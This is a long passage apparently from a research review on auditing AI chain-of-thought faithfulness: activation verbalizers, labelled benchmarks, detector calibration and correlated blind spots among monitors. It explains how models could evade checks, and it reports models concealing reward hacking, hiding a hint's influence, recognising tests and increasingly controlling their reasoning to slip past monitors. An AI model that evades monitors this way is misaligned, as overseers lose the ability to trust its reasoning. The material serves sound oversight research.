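In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a related prediction on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test used the reconstructor to turn each candidate description into a vector, then selected the candidate whose vector was closest to the real activation.

The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It did much less well against copies in which one claim had been made false, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright". It won 60.2% of these comparisons across 35 conversations, where chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points. The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to truth. Making one claim false increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78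 degrees.

The experiment could make the NLA look worse than it is, because Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, and NLAs often get details wrong. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and a judge would have no reason to prefer the first. The result also comes from one small model and covers only claims about the conversation. Claims about plans or motives could be easier or harder to tell apart.

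Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in larger models, deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the score depends on closeness in meaning.

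Anthropic advises treating the descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this works best in the cases that need it least. Researchers can inspect training data to explain an unexpected switch to Russian, but they have no record of what a deceptive model intends. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting what identifies a state separately from claims about its purpose, and marking those claims as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test.

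An audit of a deliberately flawed model suggests that such hypotheses are still useful. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor without access to the training data found the underlying motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with under 3% with other tools. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

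### Improvements, and a test with hints

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA can be used to detect when a hint has misled a model. They showed 30 questions to Qwen3-8B with a black square next to the correct option, then one question with the square next to a wrong option. They counted a wrong answer as influenced by the hint if the model answered correctly without the last square. A judge model read the NLA's description at that square and estimated whether the hint was responsible.

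Performance improved only during the first 100 steps of training. None of the changes Bazzani and Mossing made to the NLA affected it, though most helped on other tasks. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. They cite *Would this change your answer?*, which found NLAs no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An NLA may therefore show that a hint is present but not whether it changed the answer.

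The changes helped more elsewhere. Giving the verbalizer activations from many layers made it better at detecting concepts the researchers had injected at an earlier layer. A brief final phase of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. Descriptions of how the model solved maths problems also got worse after the first 100 training steps, even though the reconstruction kept improving.

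Anthropic's NLAs generate about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that an auditor can skip most positions by ranking them according to where they fall in the conversation, such as in the user's message or at the start of the reply. On three of four datasets, reading the top 5% retained 95.8% of the success rate of reading every position, where success meant finding at least one description of the threat. The ranking depended on labelled examples of similar threats, so it may not work for a threat that nobody has anticipated.

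### Reading the descriptions in practice

Researchers should look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, then confirm them with a different check. Suppose a researcher reads descriptions at ten tokens in the Saturn argument, and eight mention an answer favoured by an authority while one mentions a telescope. The mentions of an authority are worth following up, but the telescope is probably made up.

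A recurring theme in the descriptions is weak evidence on its own here, because the professor is in the prompt and all ten activations can reflect that. The researcher should also read descriptions from hinted runs that ended in Jupiter. If the authority comes up just as often in those, the theme does not distinguish runs that followed the hint from runs that didn't. The researcher can then test whether the hint changed the answers by removing the professor from the prompt and asking the question another 100 times.

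If the recurring theme in the descriptions is that the model recognises a test, the researcher can make the scenario more realistic and check whether the descriptions and the model's behaviour change. If only the descriptions change, the model may have recognised the test without this affecting its behaviour.

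## Calibrating the checks on cases where the truth is known

A detector of unfaithful reasoning can appear to work while measuring something else, such as whether the answer is wrong or the reasoning is long. To check, researchers have to run it on cases where they know whether the reasoning was faithful. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so the label on each case rests on indirect evidence. Comparing detectors with each other does not establish what any of them measures. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trains models to score better on one faithfulness metric and checks whether the other metrics agree, but does not claim that any of them is valid.

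### Sources of ground truth

Most labels come from one of four sources.

| Source | How a case gets its label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Experts read the reasoning and judge whether it is genuine | The experts see only the text |
| Hints | The model switches to the hinted answer and does not mention the hint | The switch may be due to chance, and judges disagree about what counts as a mention |
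| Instructed rationalization | Researchers give the model an answer and tell it to justify it | Justifying an answer on request may differ from doing so spontaneously |
| Trained secrets | Researchers train a model to have a goal and deny it | The model may not believe that it has the goal |

Hint labels depend on a judgment about whether the text admits using the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared ways of making this judgment on the 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me* in which a hint influenced the model. The results differed most for hints that cite a professor. A keyword search backed by three judge models found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of these cases, while a single stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found one in 53.9%.

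Cohen's kappa measures how far two labelling methods agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each method says yes. Here the methods agreed on 56.5% of cases and would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, so kappa is 0.028/0.463, or about 0.06. In 883 cases only the keyword method found an acknowledgment, and in two cases only the strict judge did.

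In a typical disagreement, the text mentions the professor's suggestion but gives other reasons for choosing B, and only the keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment. The choice of method also changes how models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 under one method and seventh under the other. Young recommends using at least two methods and reporting the range.

Researchers can also create labels by changing what a model takes to be true. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit two copies of a model so that both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. One copy has Berlin as the capital and the other has London. An explanation that cites Berlin is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

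$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v) \in Z} \mathbf{1}[F(u) > F(v)]$$

where $F$ is the metric and $Z$ is a set of pairs, each with a faithful explanation $u$ and an unfaithful one $v$. Guessing scores 0.5. None of the seven metrics they tested beat that on every task and model. The most reliable one, which rewords the chain of thought and checks whether the answer survives, was significantly better than guessing in five of eight tests.

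Some of the poor scores have other causes. The formula counts ties as failures, which penalises metrics that only output "faithful" or "unfaithful", because they can easily give both explanations the same verdict. On Qwen2.5-7B, yes/no versions of four metrics scored between 0.004 and 0.278, and versions with continuous scores did better on every task. On one of the four tasks, the edited models usually assigned a lower probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one, so the edit may not have worked.

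In a 2026 study, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues built tasks in which the output reveals what the model must have computed along the way. Angdembay and colleagues report that metrics based on disturbing the chain of thought scored below chance on these tasks too. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that this kind of ground truth is specific to particular tasks and may not apply to other models or settings.

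### FaithCoT-Bench

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the main collection of human labels. It collects over 1,000 chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts labelled every chain separately, discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they could not resolve. Their final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject, but two people who had not discussed the cases would probably agree less.

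The experts looked for two kinds of unfaithfulness. In post-hoc reasoning, the model argues for an answer it has already reached. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps don't really connect to the question or the answer. The most common signs were skipped steps (24%) and one-sided explanations (20%). The experts did not count a chain as unfaithful just because it contained a factual or logical error.

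One question asked what "coma" originally stood for. The model traced the word to a Greek term for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it did not stand for anything. The experts labelled the chain unfaithful because they thought it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. Another reader could disagree, since a Greek origin is a good reason to think a word is not an acronym. The label describes a perceived flaw in the argument, and nobody tested what produced the answer.

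Shen and colleagues then tested eleven detectors against these labels. Language models acting as judges generally did best. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning worked fairly well on algebra, where each step depends closely on the one before, but less well on questions that test knowledge. The judging prompt published with the benchmark uses much the same definitions as the experts' instructions, which may have helped the judges agree with the experts.

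### Wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning

The audit by Angdembay and colleagues asked what detectors pick up when they match these labels. Of the chains in the public release, 1,303 had complete labels:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 | 45% |

About 69% of the unfaithful chains ended in a wrong answer, so a "detector" that flags every wrong answer would do fairly well. The AUROC of a yes/no test is the average of two shares: the unfaithful cases it flags and the faithful cases it passes. From the counts above, that is

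$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{233}{340} + \frac{682}{963}\right) \approx 0.70$$

The audit reports a baseline score of 0.696 for the 633 chains on which it could compute every algorithmic metric. This baseline requires the correct answer, which an auditor rarely knows, so it isn't a usable method. No algorithmic metric beat it. The best scored 0.651, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

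A prompted judge did beat the baseline. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the question and the full response, but not the correct answer, and asked it for an unfaithfulness score from 0 to 100. Its AUROC on all the labelled chains was 0.782, which is 0.079 above the baseline on the same chains.

They then scored correct and wrong answers separately, so a detector could not raise its score by spotting wrong answers.

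| Detector | AUROC, wrong answers | AUROC, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal, reversed | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Movement of the answer between steps, reversed | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Number of steps that earlier text does not support | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Total number of steps | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Prompted judge | 0.679 | 0.830 |

On wrong answers, no algorithmic metric did detectably better than chance, though the uncertainty allows for a modest effect, with an AUROC of up to about 0.60 for step removal. On correct answers, several metrics had some success, but the number of unsupported steps mostly reflects the total number of steps. When the researchers used the share of unsupported steps instead, the AUROC on correct answers fell to 0.528.

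The judge's pooled AUROC of 0.679 on wrong answers also slightly overstates how well it distinguishes honest mistakes from unfaithful ones. Within each of the four models, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66, so part of the pooled score comes from differences between models and subjects. The judge did well in algebra (0.880) but scored only 0.604 to 0.636 in the other three subjects.

### Why the step-removal score is inverted

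Tests that damage a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them, reworded them or replaced them with dots. They took an unchanged answer after a cut or a mistake as a sign that the model had reached it independently of the text. In the truncation test, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems and less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. They presented each test as a way to rule out one type of unfaithfulness and considered none of them conclusive.

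The model could also answer the science questions without a chain of thought. On the easiest set, its accuracy was 96% either way. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examined a simpler score from the same work, which counts how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. After correction for models' preference for particular answer letters, the score tracked accuracy closely ($R^2 = 0.74$) across models and question sets. A high score for unfaithfulness may therefore mean only that the model is good at the task.

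The version in FaithCoT-Bench removes one step at a time:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a^* \mid C) - P(a^* \mid C \setminus s_i)\right|$$

Here $C$ is the chain of thought, $T$ is its number of steps, $s_i$ is the step removed and $a^*$ is the model's answer. A high score means the answer depends on the written steps, which should indicate faithfulness. But the AUROC against the human labels was 0.349, meaning that unfaithful chains usually scored higher than faithful ones.

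The Saturn question shows how this can happen, using illustrative numbers. Suppose a model has learned that Jupiter has the shortest day and explains this answer in three sentences. Removing each sentence in turn changes the probability of "Jupiter" by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, because the model can fill in whatever is missing. The score is 0.02. In another run, the model answers "Saturn" and cites its flattened shape. Once the hint is removed, the model has no other basis for that answer, so removing each sentence in turn changes the probability of "Saturn" by 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. The score is 0.30, which makes the rationalization look far more faithful than the real solution.

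The averages fit this account. Among correct answers, faithful chains averaged 0.230 and unfaithful ones 0.405, and the AUROC was 0.333. Among wrong answers, where the model had no correct solution to rely on, the AUROC was 0.470, which is compatible with chance.

Angdembay and colleagues found the same inversion on chains where a hint had changed the answer, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This adds limited support because the genuine chains came from questions the model had solved without help, while the others came from questions it had first got wrong. The genuine chains were therefore bound to be less sensitive to missing steps. The score appears to measure how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. Resampled interventions also measure this, but they let the model finish its reasoning.

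### Which training data transfer

The audit also trained linear probes to separate faithful from unfaithful chains, using activations recorded at the end of each response. This was possible only for the two open-weight models. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer, with a $p$-value adjusted for choosing that layer.

| Answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.71 ($p$ = 0.01 to 0.03) | 0.62 ($p$ = 0.32) |
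| Correct | 0.76 ($p$ = 0.19) | 0.70 ($p$ = 0.014) |

The probes detected unfaithful chains among wrong answers for Llama and among correct answers for Qwen. The highest number in the table, for Llama on correct answers, is not significant because that group had only 26 unfaithful chains. In both models, a probe trained on wrong answers did no better than chance on correct answers, and vice versa. Unfaithful mistakes and rationalized correct answers may therefore be different phenomena, but the samples are too small to tell.

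On Llama's wrong answers, where the algorithmic metrics failed, combining the probe with the judge also worked better than using either alone. The judge had an AUROC of 0.599 and the probe 0.656, and averaging their scores gave 0.699. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05). These results come from 144 chains and a single model.

Human labels are too scarce to train large detectors, so the researchers constructed more examples in two ways. For instructed rationalization, they gave a model the correct answer to a maths problem and told it to write convincing steps towards it. For hint-induced flips, they asked each question without a hint. If the model got it wrong, they asked again and added "I think the answer is [correct answer], but I'm not sure". They kept the model's reasoning if it switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion.

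Probes could detect instructed rationalization in all seven models tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.81. The same kind of probe failed on the human-labelled chains. Its average AUROC across layers was 0.431 on Llama's wrong answers, and it was not significantly above chance for either model on correct answers. A developer who trained and tested a detector only on instructed examples would therefore see good results from a tool that may not work on spontaneous cases.

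Probes trained on hint-induced flips transferred in some settings. A probe trained on Llama's flips in maths scored 0.616 on its human-labelled wrong answers ($p$ = 0.017). Differences in difficulty probably don't explain this, because a probe given only the questions scored 0.413. Training on Llama's flips in logic gave no transfer. For Qwen, training on maths gave no transfer, while training on logic gave a weak effect (0.553) that might not remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

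The flips transferred to wrong answers, which is odd because every flip ended in a correct answer. The researchers do not know what the two sets have in common. The hint labels are also noisy. Llama solved 59% of its flipped questions when asked once more without the hint, so chance could explain many of the flips.

Deception detectors also do worse on unfamiliar data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* partly fixes this by restricting a probe to a few of the main directions in which its training activations vary. On three unfamiliar sets of deception examples, the restricted probes did nearly as well as probes trained on those sets. The result covers one model, and someone still has to find which directions carry over to new data.

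### How far to trust the human labels

The annotators probably knew which answers were correct when they judged the reasoning. A wrong answer makes its argument look worse, so some of the link between mistakes and unfaithfulness may come from the labelling. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues that human judgments of faithfulness may be methodologically unsound because even careful experts can't see the computation behind a text.

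The size of the link also depends on the version of the data. In the counts that Shen and colleagues published with the benchmark, 52% of unfaithful chains had wrong answers, compared with 69% in the later release. Until July 2026, the release's documentation also reversed the codes for correct and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups. Angdembay and colleagues discovered the error by comparing the codes with the stored answers.

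A measure that uses no human labels gives a different picture. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, have a language model work out which earlier steps logically support the final answer. They then measure how much the tested model's prediction of its answer depends on those steps ($D_2$), and how much it changes when the model also sees the remaining steps ($D_1$):

$$\text{unfaithfulness of the answer} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

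If the supporting steps contribute 0.38 and the others 0.02, the score is 0.05 (illustrative numbers). In a test of the measure, Qwen3-30B was told privately that an expert approved of its answer, and was ordered not to reveal this. The average score rose from 0.031 to 0.050 on a set of maths problems.

This score was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct, but it rose with the model's uncertainty about its answer, with correlations between 0.330 and 0.796 across models and question sets. The formula may explain part of this correlation. If a model is almost certain of its answer after reading the supporting steps, the other steps can hardly change its prediction, so $D_1$ has to be small.

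One study uses human judgments of arguments and the other measures statistical dependence, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But the link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers could be specific to FaithCoT-Bench. A detector might also score well by tracking uncertainty, so researchers should test for that as well as for correctness.

### A calibration protocol

These results suggest a way to test a detector before relying on it. In the professor example, the test would work as follows.

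1. Fix the labels. Ask each question many times with and without the professor, so that a chance switch does not count as the hint's influence. Use a loose and a strict definition of acknowledgment, and report results for both.
2. Hold out whole questions, not just individual chains. FaithCoT-Bench has almost four chains per question.
3. Hold out types of hint. Train on hints from a professor, for instance, and test on hints from an answer key. In a 2026 experiment with lies in 12 settings, Anthropic similarly trained detectors on half of the types of lie and tested them on the other half. If possible, also test on human-labelled chains without hints.
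4. Report correct and wrong answers separately, and break the results down by model and subject. A pooled score can exceed the score for every model in it, as the judge's did on wrong answers.
5. Compare the detector with trivial baselines: whether the answer is correct, how long the reasoning is, how uncertain the model is, and what a classifier can predict from the question alone. On the hint-induced flips in maths, probes that saw only the question reached an AUROC of 0.646 for Llama and 0.664 for Qwen. Probes that also saw the reasoning reached 0.752 and 0.835, so much of their apparent success did not require any reasoning to read.
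6. Correct for choosing the best layer, either with a permutation test or by using the training data alone to choose it. For Llama's wrong answers, choosing the layer within the training data lowered the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.67.
7. Set the threshold before the test and report false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, chose a threshold that 1% of ordinary chat responses would exceed. A test of unfaithful reasoning also needs the false-alarm rate on honest mistakes, which are much harder to distinguish from the target.

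The last step can change the verdict on a detector. Suppose one flags 1% of ordinary chats, 30% of honest mistakes and 60% of unfaithful wrong answers (illustrative numbers). If 45% of wrong answers are unfaithful, as in FaithCoT-Bench, the share of its flags on wrong answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.60}{0.45 \times 0.60 + 0.55 \times 0.30} \approx 0.62$$

An auditor who flagged wrong answers at random would be right 45% of the time, so the detector is much less useful here than one would expect from its 1% false-alarm rate on chats.

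## How much redundancy is needed when a model may be evading the checks

Calibration measures each check's miss rate, the share of unfaithful cases it fails to flag. That rate applies to new cases only if they resemble the ones used for calibration. When a model leaves out the professor's opinion by accident, the omission is unrelated to the checks, so each check should miss it about as often as it did in calibration. But if the model is evading the checks, its unfaithful cases are mostly the kinds they miss, so the measured miss rates are too low. This is true whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

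Researchers can look for evasion by varying whether the model has reason to expect a check. Suppose the model mentions the professor in 30 of 100 runs with the hint, but in only 12 of 100 when the prompt adds a notice that a monitor will read the reasoning (illustrative numbers). The 18-point gap is about 3.2 standard errors, so the notice very probably changed the text. Accidental omissions should not depend on the notice. However, the notice may make the model write less about everything, so researchers should compare reasoning of similar length and count mentions of some harmless detail as a control.

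### What a model has to keep consistent

To pass a check while hiding the professor's influence, a model has to keep a particular kind of evidence consistent with its stated reasons.

| Check | Evidence that has to fit the stated reasons |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitor | The wording of one text |
| Fresh samples | The reasons given in all samples from the same prompt |
| Simulation test, or asking again without the hint | The answers to every changed question |
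| Resampling from a sentence | How often each answer follows when the sentence is missing |
| Probe or activation verbalizer | The activations at the layers and tokens that researchers read |

An explanation can pass a monitor just by never mentioning the professor. To pass the behavioural checks, the model would also have to answer Saturn about as often whether or not the question mentions the professor, and answer Jupiter when the question makes Jupiter the flatter planet. A model that did this on every changed question would no longer be following the professor, and its explanation would be close to true.

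The exception is a model that recognises the changed questions as a test and answers them differently from ordinary ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Apollo Research found remarks about being evaluated in 41.1% of the model's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly because of this, Apollo did not treat the model's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

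Changed questions should therefore look like ordinary use. In one set of tests, OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks, kept the earlier conversation and had the model write a new final turn with simulated tools. A judge model then tried to pick the real record from each pair of real and simulated records. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

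A model may not need to control its activations at all, because probes and verbalizers already miss many cases.

### How miss rates combine

Using several checks is a form of defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers adopting this strategy to limit the impact of any one safeguard's failure. Extra checks help less if they fail on the same cases as the others.

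Suppose three checks each miss 20% of unfaithful cases, and an auditor investigates whenever at least one check flags a case. Suppose also that the checks fail independently, meaning that among unfaithful cases, a miss by one check does not change the chance of a miss by another. The probability that all three miss an unfaithful case is then 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that 10% of unfaithful cases lie in a shared blind spot, where every check fails. Each check still misses 20% overall, so it must miss 11.1% of the cases outside the blind spot. If the checks are independent there, the joint miss rate for $k$ checks is

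$$P(\text{all miss}) = b + (1-b)\left(\frac{m-b}{1-b}\right)^k$$

where $b$ is the share of cases in the blind spot and $m$ is each check's overall miss rate.

| Size of shared blind spot | One check | Two checks | Three checks | Six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 1% of cases | 20% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 10% of cases | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

Adding checks that share a blind spot never brings the joint miss rate below the size of that blind spot. Even a shared blind spot of 1%, too small to notice in the results of a single check, more than doubles the joint miss rate of three checks.

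The table assumes that new cases fall into the blind spot as often as the calibration cases did. If an evading model puts 90% of its unfaithful cases there, average miss rates no longer apply. The three checks together will miss at least 90% of that model's unfaithful cases, although the checks are no worse than before.

Researchers can test for dependence between checks by running them all on the same known cases. Among 200 unfaithful cases, two independent checks that each miss 20% should both miss about 8. If they share a blind spot covering 10% of the cases, they should both miss about 22, a difference too large to attribute to chance. To confirm with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.8%, researchers need about 370 unfaithful cases, even if the checks catch every one. The result applies only to the kinds of cases they included.

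Adding checks also increases false alarms. If three independent checks each flag 1% of faithful cases, together they will flag about 3% of those cases (1 − 0.99³). If they tend to flag the same faithful cases, the total will be closer to 1%. Dependence between checks therefore reduces false alarms, although it also increases misses.

An auditor could instead require flags from at least two of the three checks. If the checks are independent, this cuts false alarms to about 0.03% but raises the miss rate from 0.8% to 10.4%. If 1 case in 100 is unfaithful, about 97% of the cases flagged under this rule are unfaithful, compared with about 25% when a single flag is enough. Requiring two flags is better when a flag has serious consequences, while a single flag is enough for early screening, where it only leads to another test.

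### Programs and models that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several people separately write versions of the same program and the system uses the output that most versions produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports new interest in it now that language models have made programs cheap to write. The method works well only if the versions fail on different inputs.

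Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and required every program to pass 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

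Six programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight failed at once on two inputs.

The programmers had independently made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults affected programs from both universities.

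Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Something similar could happen with checks on reasoning. Researchers can repair a check when another check catches a case it missed, but they never notice the cases that all the checks miss.

The experiment used a single small program. Knight and Leveson conclude that calculations assuming independence may overstate the benefits of redundancy, not that redundancy is useless. Some proponents of the method disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software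 needs.

Language models make correlated errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, and between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. The measure treats all wrong answers alike, though accurate models may agree on one because it is nearly right.

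A panel of three strong judges may therefore be worth much less than three independent opinions. All three could accept the flattening argument for the same reason, that Saturn is the most tempting wrong answer. The British AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that monitors from the same model family may have similar blind spots, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026).

### What the checks have in common

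Checks that look different may depend on the same data, labels or model.

| Shared component | Checks that may use it | Cases they could all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from hint experiments | Probes, text classifiers, thresholds for monitors | Influences unlike the planted hints |
| One judge model | Counting mentions of a hint, monitoring the reasoning, grading a verbalizer's descriptions | Wording that this judge misreads |
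| Activations from one layer | Probes, verbalizers | Information held in other layers |
| The tested model itself | Verbalizers that began as copies of it, self-report | Anything the model describes poorly |

Labels are easy to overlook because they do not appear in the finished detector. Several detectors could all do well on Cooney and colleagues' data and still miss lies that the chain of thought also conceals, because the data contain no such lies.

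Some combinations of detectors seem to add new evidence, as the judge and the probe did on Llama's wrong answers in FaithCoT-Bench. But two detectors whose scores are uncorrelated overall can still miss the same few unfaithful cases, so researchers need to count the cases that both miss.

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers avoid shared faults by looking for ways several components could fail together and then changing the designs, rather than by relying on separately produced designs. An auditor can do the same by listing the data, labels and models behind each check and replacing whatever appears most often. For example, if one judge model both counts mentions of the professor and grades the verbalizer's descriptions, a judge from another developer could take over one of these tasks.

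### How far models can control their chains of thought

The chain of thought is weaker evidence if a model can control what appears in it. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities published CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks that measures this ability. Each task combines an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) calls the test a practical proxy. A better test would use models that have bad goals of their own and a reason to hide them.

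Press reports gave different results for the same study. *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports scores from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* (Shivam, 2026) gives a maximum of about 15.4% for all the models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI gives 15.4% as the highest score for any "current frontier model". By then Anthropic had released newer models, two of which were in the study, so OpenAI's figure probably excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If so, the maximum is 36.1% for all the models tested and 15.4% for the current ones.

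Most models scored below 10%, although they followed such instructions in 37.8% to 69.3% of their final answers, according to The Decoder. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score by at most four percentage points. Larger open-weight models had more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

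By September, that conclusion no longer held for OpenAI's newest model. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. At 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with 1.7% of the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol with 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra with 60.9%. In GPT-6 Astra, control increased during reinforcement learning instead of falling, and OpenAI is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the chains directly, and it found that control rose together with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning.

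The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Tomek Korbak, a co-author of the March post, was "deeply worried" by the trend and said that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". Two months later, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

The text still has some value despite these results. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra could hide reasoning that a task requires inside unrelated text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks the model can do without writing anything down, such as following a professor's hint. A second kind of evidence also helped. In a test where the model was told to sabotage a system unnoticed, it almost never got past a sensitive monitor that had access to its actions as well as its reasoning.

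GPT-6 Astra also behaved much like the model in the Saturn case without being told to hide anything. When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted its answers, but in its chains of thought it gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. It cited the opinion in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so an auditor should read the answers as well as the reasoning.

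### Choosing checks at random

An auditor who always uses the same checks gives a model, or the process that trains it, a fixed target. Suppose there are six checks, the auditor can afford two per case, and the model can pass four of the six. If the auditor always uses two that the model can pass, the model will never be caught. If the auditor picks two at random, the chance that the model can pass both is

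$$\binom{4}{2} \Big/ \binom{6}{2} = \frac{6}{15} = 0.4$$

so the auditor catches the model 60% of the time. With three random checks, this rises to 80%. If the model can pass five of the six, two random checks catch it only a third of the time, and if it can pass all six, random choice makes no difference.

The calculation assumes that the model cannot predict which checks will be chosen and that a check it cannot pass always flags it. If such a check flags it only 80% of the time, two random checks catch it 49% of the time. Under the original assumptions, a model that hides an influence in five separately audited cases has a 0.4⁵, or about 1%, chance of escaping detection in all of them. This figure holds even if the checks are highly dependent, as long as the auditor makes a new random choice for each case.

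The auditor should choose which checks to run only after the model's stated reasoning is fixed, so that the reasoning can't depend on the choice. If a check uses a changed version of the question, the model still has to answer it, so the auditor should ask it in a separate conversation with nothing to link it to the original question.

Running all six checks would catch this model every time. Choosing checks at random is useful when running all six would take too many resources, or when the auditor wants to save some checks for later.

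### Keeping some checks out of training

Training a model against a detector can teach it to evade that detector. A check that was not used in training can help show whether a better score reflects more faithful reasoning or only evasion. For example, a model trained with Counterfactual Simulation Training should be tested with a different simulator and with types of hints that were not in its training data.

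OpenAI did something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompts designed to extract harmful help. Other models wrote the prompts, and half of the prompts came from a model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI has a stricter policy for chains of thought, and says it does not apply optimisation pressure directly to those of its frontier models. The Decoder explains that even rewarding shorter or more readable reasoning could weaken the connection between the reasoning and what the model does.

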